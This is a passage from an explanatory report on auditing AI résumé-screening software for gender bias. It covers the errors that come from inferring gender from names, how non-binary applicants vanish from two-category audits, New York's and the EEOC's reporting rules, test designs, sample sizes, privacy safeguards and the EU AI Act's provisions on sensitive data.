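Leave non-binary people aside for a moment, and let a hiring system select women at rate w and men at rate m. An auditor has only inferred labels. Women make up a share a of the people labeled female and a share b of the people labeled male. The selection rates that the auditor measures are

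labeled female: a × w + (1 − a) × m = m + a × (w − m)

labeled male: b × w + (1 − b) × m = m + b × (w − m)

Subtracting the second from the first gives

measured gap = (a − b) × (w − m)

So the auditor measures only a fraction, a − b, of the true gap. If the system selects 20 percent of women and 30 percent of men, the true gap is 10 points. The auditor measures 90 percent of that, or 9 points, with good labels (a = 0.95 and b = 0.05), but only 20 percent, or 2 points, with weakly gendered names (a = 0.6 and b = 0.4). Detecting a 2-point gap with the same confidence as a 10-point gap takes about 25 times as many applicants.

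Based on the error rates from the survey of scholars, an audit would capture much less of a gap among Chinese scholars than in the whole sample. For the whole sample, a is about 0.97 and b about 0.05, so 93 percent of a gap would remain. For Chinese scholars, assuming equal numbers of women and men, a is 57 ÷ 70, or 0.81, and b is 43 ÷ 130, or 0.33, so only 48 percent would remain. If an employer discriminated against Chinese women as much as against other women, an audit with these labels would suggest that Chinese women faced about half as much discrimination as other women.

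Errors in inferring gender could change the outcome of an audit. Auditors often report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, and a common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. If the true selection rates are 20 and 30 percent, the ratio is 0.67. With the error rates for Chinese scholars, the measured rates would be 21.9 and 26.7 percent, and the ratio would be 0.82.

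An auditor who knew a and b could divide the measured gap by a − b to recover the true gap. Learning a and b requires asking at least some of the applicants for their gender, and the correction also depends on an assumption that hiring software may well violate.

### When the software reads the names

The derivation uses the same w for women labeled female and women labeled male, so it assumes that the name makes no difference once gender is fixed. A woman called Logan would have the same chance as a woman called Olivia. That might be roughly true if the system never sees names, although names are related to age, ethnicity and class, which can affect the outcome in other ways. It is a poor assumption for a language model that reads the whole résumé, since changing only the name in a biography can change such a model's answer.

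At the opposite extreme, the software reacts only to the name. Suppose 1,000 applicants have names whose bearers are 60 percent female, and another 1,000 have names whose bearers are 40 percent female. The software selects 20 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second, whatever the applicants' gender. An auditor who labels the first group female and the second male measures an undiluted gap of 10 points, because the labels divide the applicants by name, the only thing the software reacts to.

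The true gap between women and men is only 2 points. Of the 1,000 women, 600 are in the first group and 400 are in the second, so the software selects 24 percent of the women. By the same reasoning, it selects 26 percent of the men. An auditor who tried to correct for dilution by dividing 10 points by 0.2 would get 50 points, or 25 times the true gap.

Lockhart and colleagues accept inferred gender labels in studies of reactions to names, so this audit could still report that the software favors people with male-sounding names.

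### Forcing a label, dropping names or weighting

Instead of giving everyone the more likely label, auditors can drop people with ambiguous names or use each name's probability of being female directly. One common way to use the probabilities is to calculate weighted averages, in which a person with a 60 percent female name counts as 0.6 of a woman and 0.4 of a man. Another is to fit a line relating selection rates to these probabilities, then take the difference between the predicted rates for a name that is 0 percent female and one that is 100 percent female.

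The next table shows the results of applying these methods to the same 2,000 applicants. In the first column of results, the system selects 20 percent of women and 30 percent of men, regardless of their names. In the second, its selections depend only on names, as above. All figures are in percentage points.

| | Selection depends on gender | Selection depends on the name |
|---|---|---|
| True gap between women and men | 10 | 2 |
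| Forced labels | 2 | 10 |
| Weighted averages | 0.4 | 2 |
| Fitted line | 10 | 50 |

The fitted line is right in the first case and wildly wrong in the second. Weighted averages are right in the second case, but in the first they dilute the gap even more than forced labels do. If p is a name's probability of being female, the fraction that survives weighting in the first case is

variance of p ÷ (mean of p × (1 − mean of p)) = 0.01 ÷ 0.25 = 0.04

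So weighting by probability isn't automatically safer than forcing a label. The right method depends on how the system makes its decisions, which is what the auditor is trying to find out. A real system could easily react to the name, pronouns and the rest of the résumé, which would put it somewhere between the two columns.

The example is deliberately extreme. If the names were 95 and 5 percent female, the three methods would estimate gaps of 9, 8.1 and 10 points in the first case, where the true gap is 10. In the second case, where the true gap is 9, they would estimate 10, 9 and 11.1 points. The choice of method therefore matters little for most American names, but it does matter for ambiguous names and for groups whose names lose their gender cue when written in the Latin alphabet.

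Dropping ambiguous names would leave nobody in the 60–40 example. In real data it leaves most people, but the selection is uneven. In one of the datasets that Van Buskirk and colleagues used, 85 percent of the men had common, strongly gendered names, compared with 78 percent of the women. Men made up 72.7 percent of the dataset. The estimate of their share was 73.2 percent with everyone the tool could label, and 74.5 percent with only the strongly gendered names. Keeping only those names made the individual labels more accurate but the estimate of men's share less accurate.

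The loss is also uneven across ethnic groups. In another of their datasets, 47 percent of people whose names a separate tool classified as Chinese had a name that was weakly gendered or missing from the sources, compared with 5 percent for names classified as English. An audit that dropped these names would avoid most of the dilution, but it would leave out many of the Chinese applicants.

*Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods on a much larger scale. "Discretization" means turning probabilities into single labels. The study covered race rather than gender, using commercial predictions for 6.4 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race on registration forms. The last column gives the total gap, summed over five racial and ethnic groups, between each group's share of the labels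 and its share of the voters.

| Method | Voters labeled | Correct labels | Total error in group shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely label | 100% | 84.4% | 15.0 points |
| Most likely label, if at least 80% likely | 67.9% | 92.8% | 35.2 points |
| Random label, drawn according to the probabilities | 100% | 77.6% | 7.4 points |
| Labels chosen to match the expected group totals | 100% | 84.1% | 7.4 points |

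Labeling each voter with their most likely race undercounted Black voters by 28.2 percent. Of this, 16.3 points came from errors in the probabilities and 11.9 from turning them into labels. The labeling error would remain even if the probabilities were perfect. If each of 100 voters has a 40 percent chance of being Black and a 60 percent chance of being white, about 40 are Black, but all 100 get the label "white." Dropping uncertain cases made the individual labels more accurate but the group shares much less accurate, as it did in the gender data.

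The last method assigns some people the less likely gender for their name so that the group totals are more accurate. It lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points and halved the error in the group shares. This helps with counting people, but an auditor still can't tell which of two applicants called Charlie is a woman, so the method can't correct for how mislabeling shrinks a measured gap.

Dong and colleagues recommend using the probabilities directly where possible. In their analysis of voter turnout by race and income, the probabilities gave the same results as self-reported race, while single labels did not. This is good evidence for turnout but weaker evidence for hiring software, whose output may depend on the same names that the probabilities come from.

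The bias from single labels should usually be milder for women and men than for Black and white voters in North Carolina, because women and men are closer in number. It would be worst for non-binary people because, as Dong and colleagues point out, the smaller a group is, the less often it is anyone's most likely label. In the earlier example with invented numbers, about one in seven people with an ambiguous name was non-binary. Even with a "non-binary" label and perfectly accurate probabilities, a tool that had to choose the most likely label for each person would still label all seven "woman" or "man."

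### A group that disappears

An audit can give a perfect score to a system that treats non-binary people much worse than everyone else. For example, a system might screen 10,000 applicants, of whom 4,950 are women, 4,950 are men and 100 are non-binary. It selects 20 percent of both the women and the men, but only 10 percent of the non-binary applicants. The auditor infers gender from names, using software that happens to label half of the non-binary applicants female and half male.

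| Inferred label | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 4,950 + 50 = 5,000 | 990 + 5 = 995 | 19.9% |
| Male | 4,950 + 50 = 5,000 | 990 + 5 = 995 | 19.9% |

The measured impact ratio is 19.9 ÷ 19.9, or 1.00, but the true ratio for non-binary applicants is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. The dilution formula gives the same result if a and b now stand for the share of non-binary people under each label. Both shares are 0.01, so a − b is zero, and so is the measured gap.

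Splitting the non-binary applicants unevenly between the two labels would hardly help. If the software labeled all 100 of them female, the rate for that label would be 1,000 ÷ 5,050, or 19.8 percent, and the ratio would be 0.99. If the system had rejected all 100, the ratio would still be 0.98. The group is too small for any discrimination against it to bring the ratio in a two-label audit near 0.8.

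100 people are enough to detect a difference this large. At a selection rate of 20 percent, about 20 of them should be selected, typically give or take about four by chance, but only ten were. An auditor who knew which applicants were non-binary would have fairly strong evidence of a problem.

### What New York and the federal government ask employers to count

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have hiring and promotion software audited for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, but an audit by the city's Comptroller criticized its enforcement, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

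DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires an audit to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It refers to the EEO-1, a federal form on which employers report the makeup of their workforce, for the list of categories. All its worked examples have two sex categories, male and female.

The city does not allow auditors to fill in missing data from names. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers, states that an audit cannot use "imputed or inferred data." An employer with too few records may use other employers' records or test data. DCWP requires only an explanation of where the test data came from, so an audit could apparently use invented applicants with chosen names.

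The ban on inferred data prevents the dilution described above, but it doesn't reveal the hidden group. If the 100 applicants in the example stated that they were non-binary, they would fit neither sex category. Under the rule, the auditor counts people in an "unknown category" but leaves them out of the calculations. The published ratio would then compare a 20 percent selection rate for women with a 20 percent rate for men, and would still be 1.00. In one of the rule's examples, 250 people have an unknown sex or race, compared with about 2,570 people in the table by sex. The summary must include the number of people in the unknown category, but need not include how many of them the software selected.

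Even if the form had a non-binary category, the auditor could leave it out of the impact ratios in this case, because the rule lets auditors exclude any category with less than 2 percent of the data. The summary would still have to give the excluded category's size and selection rate, so a reader could compare the 10 percent selection rate with the 20 percent rate. Auditors may report more than these minimum requirements.

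Starting in 2019, employers could report non-binary employees to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), but only in a comment box, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scrapping Nonbinary Marker Risks Muddling EEOC Workforce Reports*. The EEOC removed that option in 2025. JD Supra's *EEOC Eliminates Option to Include Nonbinary Employees in EEO-1 Reports* (2025) reports that the form's instructions now provide "only binary options (i.e., male or female)."

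The law firm Proskauer reports that the agency proposed to reduce the instructions' section on reporting by sex to that one sentence. The section would therefore contain no rule on how employers should determine an employee's sex, or rule against inferring it from a name. The form also covers employees, not applicants, so it could not show whom a hiring system rejected.

In July 2026 the EEOC proposed ending the federal requirement altogether, arguing that the burden on employers outweighs the benefits (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The proposal also covered related recordkeeping duties (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, 2026, *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*). On December 8, 2026, the commission voted 2–1 to end the data collection (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*).

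That vote creates a problem for New York, because the city's rule uses the categories that employers must report on the federal form. If employers no longer have to report anything, it is unclear which categories the rule still requires. The city could settle this by writing its own list, but it would then have to decide whether to include non-binary applicants.

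## How can an audit cover more people, and at what cost?

Auditors can include non-binary people by testing the software on invented applicants who state their pronouns or identity, by asking real applicants for their gender, or by interviewing people the software affects. Auditors learn different things from each method, so a broad audit has to combine several.

### Five designs

| Design | Question it can answer | What it leaves out |
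|---|---|---|
| Invented applicants, names from the whole scale | Does treatment change as names become more feminine, and do ambiguous names depart from the trend? | Anyone who states a non-binary identity |
| Ambiguous names crossed with pronouns | Does "they/them" change the result when the name stays the same? | Non-binary people who list other pronouns or none |
| Invented applicants, identity stated in the text | Does the software react to the word "non-binary"? | People who don't mention their identity |
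| Real applicants, self-reported gender | Does the software select non-binary applicants less often? | The cause of any gap, and groups with very few applicants |
| Interviews | What goes wrong that nobody thought to test? | How often it happens |

Tests on invented applicants need computing time but no personal data. An and colleagues used about 2,000 hours on graphics processors to test 470 names on four small models. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* used about 180,000 queries per model for its crossed test of names and pronouns and a separate test of gendered names combined.

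The first three designs can give different results even for the same group. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They signaled the user's race and gender in several ways, including a name or an explicit label such as "Black male," and measured how each signal changed the answers. Three lists of names with hardly any overlap changed the answers in almost the same way (a correlation of 0.99). The effects of names and explicit labels were less similar (0.84).

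When names signaled the user's race, the answers for Black and White users were nearly identical. Explicit labels produced a somewhat larger difference, which an auditor who used only names could have missed. The researchers report similar patterns for gender, but they tested only women and men.

Interviews are a good way to choose what to test. If a problem affects one person in ten, 20 interviews have an 88 percent chance of including at least one person who has had it (1 − 0.9²⁰), provided that the interviewees are typical of the group. The survey by Dev and colleagues found that some software doesn't recognize "A Boyd" as a name, a problem that comparing Olivia with Liam would not reveal.

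### A plan for a résumé screener

To test a language model that reads a résumé and recommends whether to interview the applicant, an auditor could sort first names into five bands by the percentage of people with each name who are female (0–2, 2–25, 25–75, 75–98 and 98–100 percent). The auditor could then pick ten names from each band within each of four racial or ethnic groups, for 200 names in all. Sampling within groups keeps a penalty for Asian names, for example, from looking like a penalty for ambiguity.

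An and colleagues' sample has enough White, Black and Asian names to fill every band, but too few Hispanic names for the three middle bands, partly because of its strict threshold for ethnicity. An auditor can relax that threshold by using surnames to signal ethnicity, as Keita and colleagues did using census lists. Names in different bands should also be similarly common and have been popular at similar times, and the Asian names should come from several countries.

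Each name then goes on the same 120 résumés in five versions: no pronouns, she/her, he/him, they/them, and no pronouns but membership of a network for non-binary professionals. The other four versions list membership of an ordinary professional network, so that all five include a membership. That makes 120,000 requests, or 240,000 with two wordings of the prompt.

| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
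| Ambiguous names and the average of the two end bands, no pronouns | Whether the model treats ambiguous names differently |
| They/them and the average of she/her and he/him, same names | Whether it reacts to "they/them" in particular |
| They/them and no pronouns, ambiguous names only | Whether an ambiguous name can stand in for stated they/them pronouns |
| Non-binary network and ordinary network, same names | Whether it reacts to a stated identity without pronouns |

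The third comparison includes the effect of listing any pronouns at all, which the auditor can estimate from the she/her and he/him versions.

The number of names limits the precision of the first comparison. If selection rates vary between names with a standard deviation of 3 points for reasons unrelated to gender, the standard error for 40 ambiguous names against 80 names at the ends is

3 × √(1/40 + 1/80) = 0.58 points

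The test would detect a true difference of 2.8 times that, or 1.6 points, about 80 percent of the time. Within one racial group, with 10 ambiguous names and 20 at the ends, the difference would have to be 3.3 points for the test to detect it as often. The other comparisons should be more precise because they compare each name with itself.

Averages can also hide erratic treatment. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes models that summarized identical résumés differently depending on the name, with no consistent advantage for any group. The auditor should therefore report how much selection rates vary from name to name, compared with how much they vary when the same request is repeated.

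### Checking the test itself

An auditor who finds no difference needs evidence that the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a clear demographic difference. To test the method's sensitivity, they added artificial gaps to some of the rankings. The analysis measured an added gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but couldn't distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero.

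An audit's results also depend on how it asks models to judge applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran had the models rate applicants, give yes-or-no decisions and rank four applicants at a time. In the rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect. When four applications were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them as ties, and they usually recognized the exercise as a bias test. But they also tied applications that differed only in a detail such as a hobby, so an auditor can't learn anything about race or gender from the ties. If an employer's software ranks applicants, the auditor should test rankings, rotate the order and vary the quality of the résumés.

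Even careful researchers can mistake a difference between applications for an effect of wording. In this study, a change in wording at first seemed to reverse one racial difference, but the reversal disappeared once the researchers accounted for the fact that the two groups of names had appeared on different applications.

### What the report may claim

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) calls for "claim discipline" in name-based audits, because a name rarely signals only one thing. An auditor of the résumé screener could fairly claim that the model selected résumés with they/them pronouns 4 points less often than the same résumés with she/her or he/him, but not that the employer selects non-binary applicants 4 points less often. Many non-binary applicants list no pronouns, their experience may differ from that in the test résumés, and a recruiter may overrule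 the model.

If an audit detects no difference, its report should state the smallest difference the test would probably have caught, and for which names, prompts and model version. Vohra and Ravikiran warn against treating their own negative result as a certificate of fairness.

### How many real applicants an audit needs

To find out how software treats the people who actually apply, the auditor needs enough of them. Suppose the software selects 20 percent of women and men but only 10 percent of non-binary applicants. With two groups of equal size, detecting this 80 percent of the time takes about 200 people in each. Fewer non-binary people are enough if the other group is so large that its selection rate is practically certain:

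n = [(1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.1 × 0.9)) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 107

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real gap at 80 percent. If 1 percent of applicants are non-binary, an audit needs about 11,000 applicants to find about 110 who are non-binary, and many more to detect a smaller gap.

| Selection rate of non-binary applicants (others: 20%) | Non-binary people needed | Total applicants, if 1% are non-binary |
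|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 40 | 4,000 |
| 10% | about 110 | 11,000 |
| 15% | about 470 | 47,000 |
| 16% | about 750 | 75,000 |

The last row corresponds to an impact ratio of 0.8, the usual warning sign. Very few employers have 75,000 applicants for comparable jobs, so most audits of a single employer couldn't reliably detect a gap of that size. These totals assume that everyone answers the gender question. If half of the non-binary applicants leave it blank, the totals double. An employer that recruits mainly students, about 5 percent of whom were non-binary in one survey, would need only about 2,000 applicants to detect the 10 percent rate.

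Minimum group sizes can give false reassurance. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits are reproducible, calculates selection rates only for groups with at least 100 records. With 100 non-binary applicants, an auditor would have roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a selection rate half everyone else's, but would usually miss a smaller gap.

Combining gender with race makes the groups even smaller. If one in eight of the 110 non-binary applicants were Black, the auditor would have about 14 Black non-binary applicants. Medical audits have the same problem. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict patients' risks, had 78 subgroups. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

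If a group is too small, no audit result for it can be conclusive. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that when a system rejects 90 percent of all applicants, even the rejection of every member of a group is statistically significant only if the group has at least 35 people. This is because 35 rejections in a row would happen about 2.5 percent of the time (0.9³⁵) even with equal treatment.

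For small groups they recommend a Bayesian interval, which is a range of selection rates that are plausible given the data. With a neutral starting assumption, 10 selections out of 100 give a range of about 6 to 17 percent, which excludes 20 percent. Two selections out of 20 give a range of about 3 to 30 percent. Both groups have an observed rate of 10 percent, but the smaller group's range is compatible with anything from severe discrimination to favorable treatment.

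Invented applicants avoid this problem because an auditor can create as many as necessary. Varying several characteristics at once also lets the auditor use each application to measure more than one effect. *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response* (2025), which concerns access to justice, gives an example with 768 cases in eight groups, enough to detect a race effect of 19 points almost every time and a gender effect of 10 points 89 percent of the time. But an auditor can't learn from invented résumés who applies, or whether some people give up when a form offers only "male" and "female."

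### Should researchers use names at all?

Gautam and colleagues argue that names should not stand in for people's identities, even in research meant to promote fairness. One practical reason is that nobody can tell how often name-based labels are wrong without asking the people concerned, and error rates from one population don't carry over to another. Rates for social scientists, most of them in the United States, are of little use for software whose users are mainly in India. An auditor therefore has to ask the applicants to know how far to trust the labels, and after asking has less need for them.

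Gautam and colleagues argue on ethical grounds that wrong labels take away people's say over who they are, and that these errors fall mostly on people whom official data already represent badly. They reject the idea that measuring fairness justifies this harm. They also point out that labels stay in use after the studies that produced them. One published list of language researchers with binary gender labels has been used for years, including labels that some of those researchers say misgender them. They recommend considering interviews and other methods that don't use names, documenting where and when the names come from, and being willing to abandon a study.

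Tests of perceived gender remain valid, as Gautam and colleagues accept, because they draw no conclusions about anyone's identity. Gautam and colleagues have more doubts about tests that use invented people, because treating a set of names as "women" reinforces the idea that names determine gender. That worry is reasonable, but auditors can largely address it by writing "feminine names" instead of "women." Abandoning name tests altogether would leave a real form of discrimination unmeasured. Gautam and colleagues have the better argument about gender labels on real applicants, because errors in those labels can also hide the gap an auditor is looking for.

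Researchers who study perception still need to check what readers perceive. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify race in a sample of their résumés, they recognized the Black and Hispanic versions almost every time but the White versions only 8 percent of the time, mostly answering "cannot tell" instead. An auditor could run the same check for gender on both the model and human readers, with "non-binary" and "cannot tell" among the options.

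### Asking applicants for their gender

Asking people to report their own gender avoids guessing, but it can expose them. An answer on a job application could reveal to an employer a gender identity that the applicant has told almost nobody about. Bogen's *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (2024), a guide from the civil liberties group Center for Democracy & Technology, lists risks that include more surveillance of marginalized communities and misuse "up to and including human rights abuses." Bogen also warns that deferring too much to privacy can obstruct work against discrimination.

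Applicants who distrust the employer may not answer a question about their gender, and those who do answer may not be typical. Suppose the software selects 10 percent of non-binary applicants who are open about their identity on their résumés and 20 percent of those who aren't. If only the first group answers the question, the audit will find a rate of 10 percent. If the two groups are the same size, the true rate is 15 percent. Collecting more applications wouldn't correct this error.

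The guide describes many safeguards an employer can use, such as having a separate team hold the answers, replacing names with codes, deleting data after a set time and letting applicants withdraw their answers. Cryptographic methods let several organizations analyze their data together without showing it to one another. That could help with very small groups, since five employers with 22 non-binary applicants each would have 110 between them. The pooled result would describe the software across all five employers and might not hold for any one of them.

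Some safeguards also make the results less precise. Differential privacy adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. If the software selected 10 of 100 non-binary applicants, the noise at one fairly common setting would typically change that count of 10 by about 1.4, which matters little. At a setting ten times as strict, the noise would typically change it by about 14, more than the count itself.

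Bogen concludes that missing demographic data doesn't have to prevent organizations from checking for bias, and doesn't excuse careless data collection. Bogen advises them to prefer methods that don't link sensitive information to individuals, take great care when inferring people's characteristics, and distinguish clearly between perceived and actual characteristics. For a résumé screener, that suggests testing with invented applicants first and asking real applicants only for information those tests can't provide.

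### The EU's rules on sensitive data

European law now lets more auditors use sensitive data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and took effect on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Previously, the Act's exception for processing sensitive data to detect bias covered only developers of "high-risk" systems. It now also covers organizations that use those systems, such as employers, and developers and users of other AI systems.

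The new Article 4a allows this only where strictly necessary, and it imposes several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough to detect and correct the bias.
- The organization limits reuse, controls access and uses measures such as pseudonyms.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
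- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The first condition favors the same order of work as Bogen's advice. An auditor who only wants to know whether a model reacts to "they/them" can use invented résumés, and so would struggle to justify collecting sensitive data. Collecting it is much easier to justify if the auditor wants to know whether real non-binary applicants fare worse. The ban on access by other parties could complicate outside audits. The employer could run the analysis and give the auditor only the totals, but then the auditor would have to trust the employer's work.

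It's less clear how the exception applies to gender. EU data protection law lists ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation among its sensitive categories, but not gender or gender identity. A record that somebody is trans could still reveal information about their health, so a cautious auditor would follow the same conditions. The ordinary rules on personal data apply in any case.

The wider exception permits checks for bias but does not require them. Developers of high-risk systems, which include most software for screening job applicants, will separately have to check for bias, but the amendments postponed that duty from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). While the amendments were still a proposal, the EU's data protection authorities asked that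 the exception remain strictly necessary and narrowly defined, with robust safeguards, the National Law Review reported.

### Reporting on a group that is too small to measure

An audit that can't measure a group should say so next to its main result, where a reader would otherwise assume that the result covers everyone. For example:

"Of 2,300 applicants, 23 said they were non-binary. The impact ratio does not include them. If the software had selected them at half the rate of other applicants, this audit would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of detecting the difference."

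The last sentence assumes that the software selects 20 percent of the other applicants. With only 23 people, the result would be statistically significant only if the software selected none of them. If the true selection rate were 10 percent, that would happen 9 percent of the time (0.9²³). The statement "We found no evidence of bias against non-binary applicants" would also be true, but it would badly mislead readers.

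The report should also state how the auditor learned people's gender, which answers the form offered, how many people left the question blank and what share of those people the software selected. If the auditor used invented applicants to make up for missing data, those results belong in a separate table, labeled as effects of names, pronouns or stated identities.

Publishing full results can compromise privacy when a group is tiny. If a table shows one non-binary applicant and no selections, colleagues may be able to work out who that applicant was. The auditor can instead publish "fewer than ten" and withhold the selection rate until several years of data can be combined.
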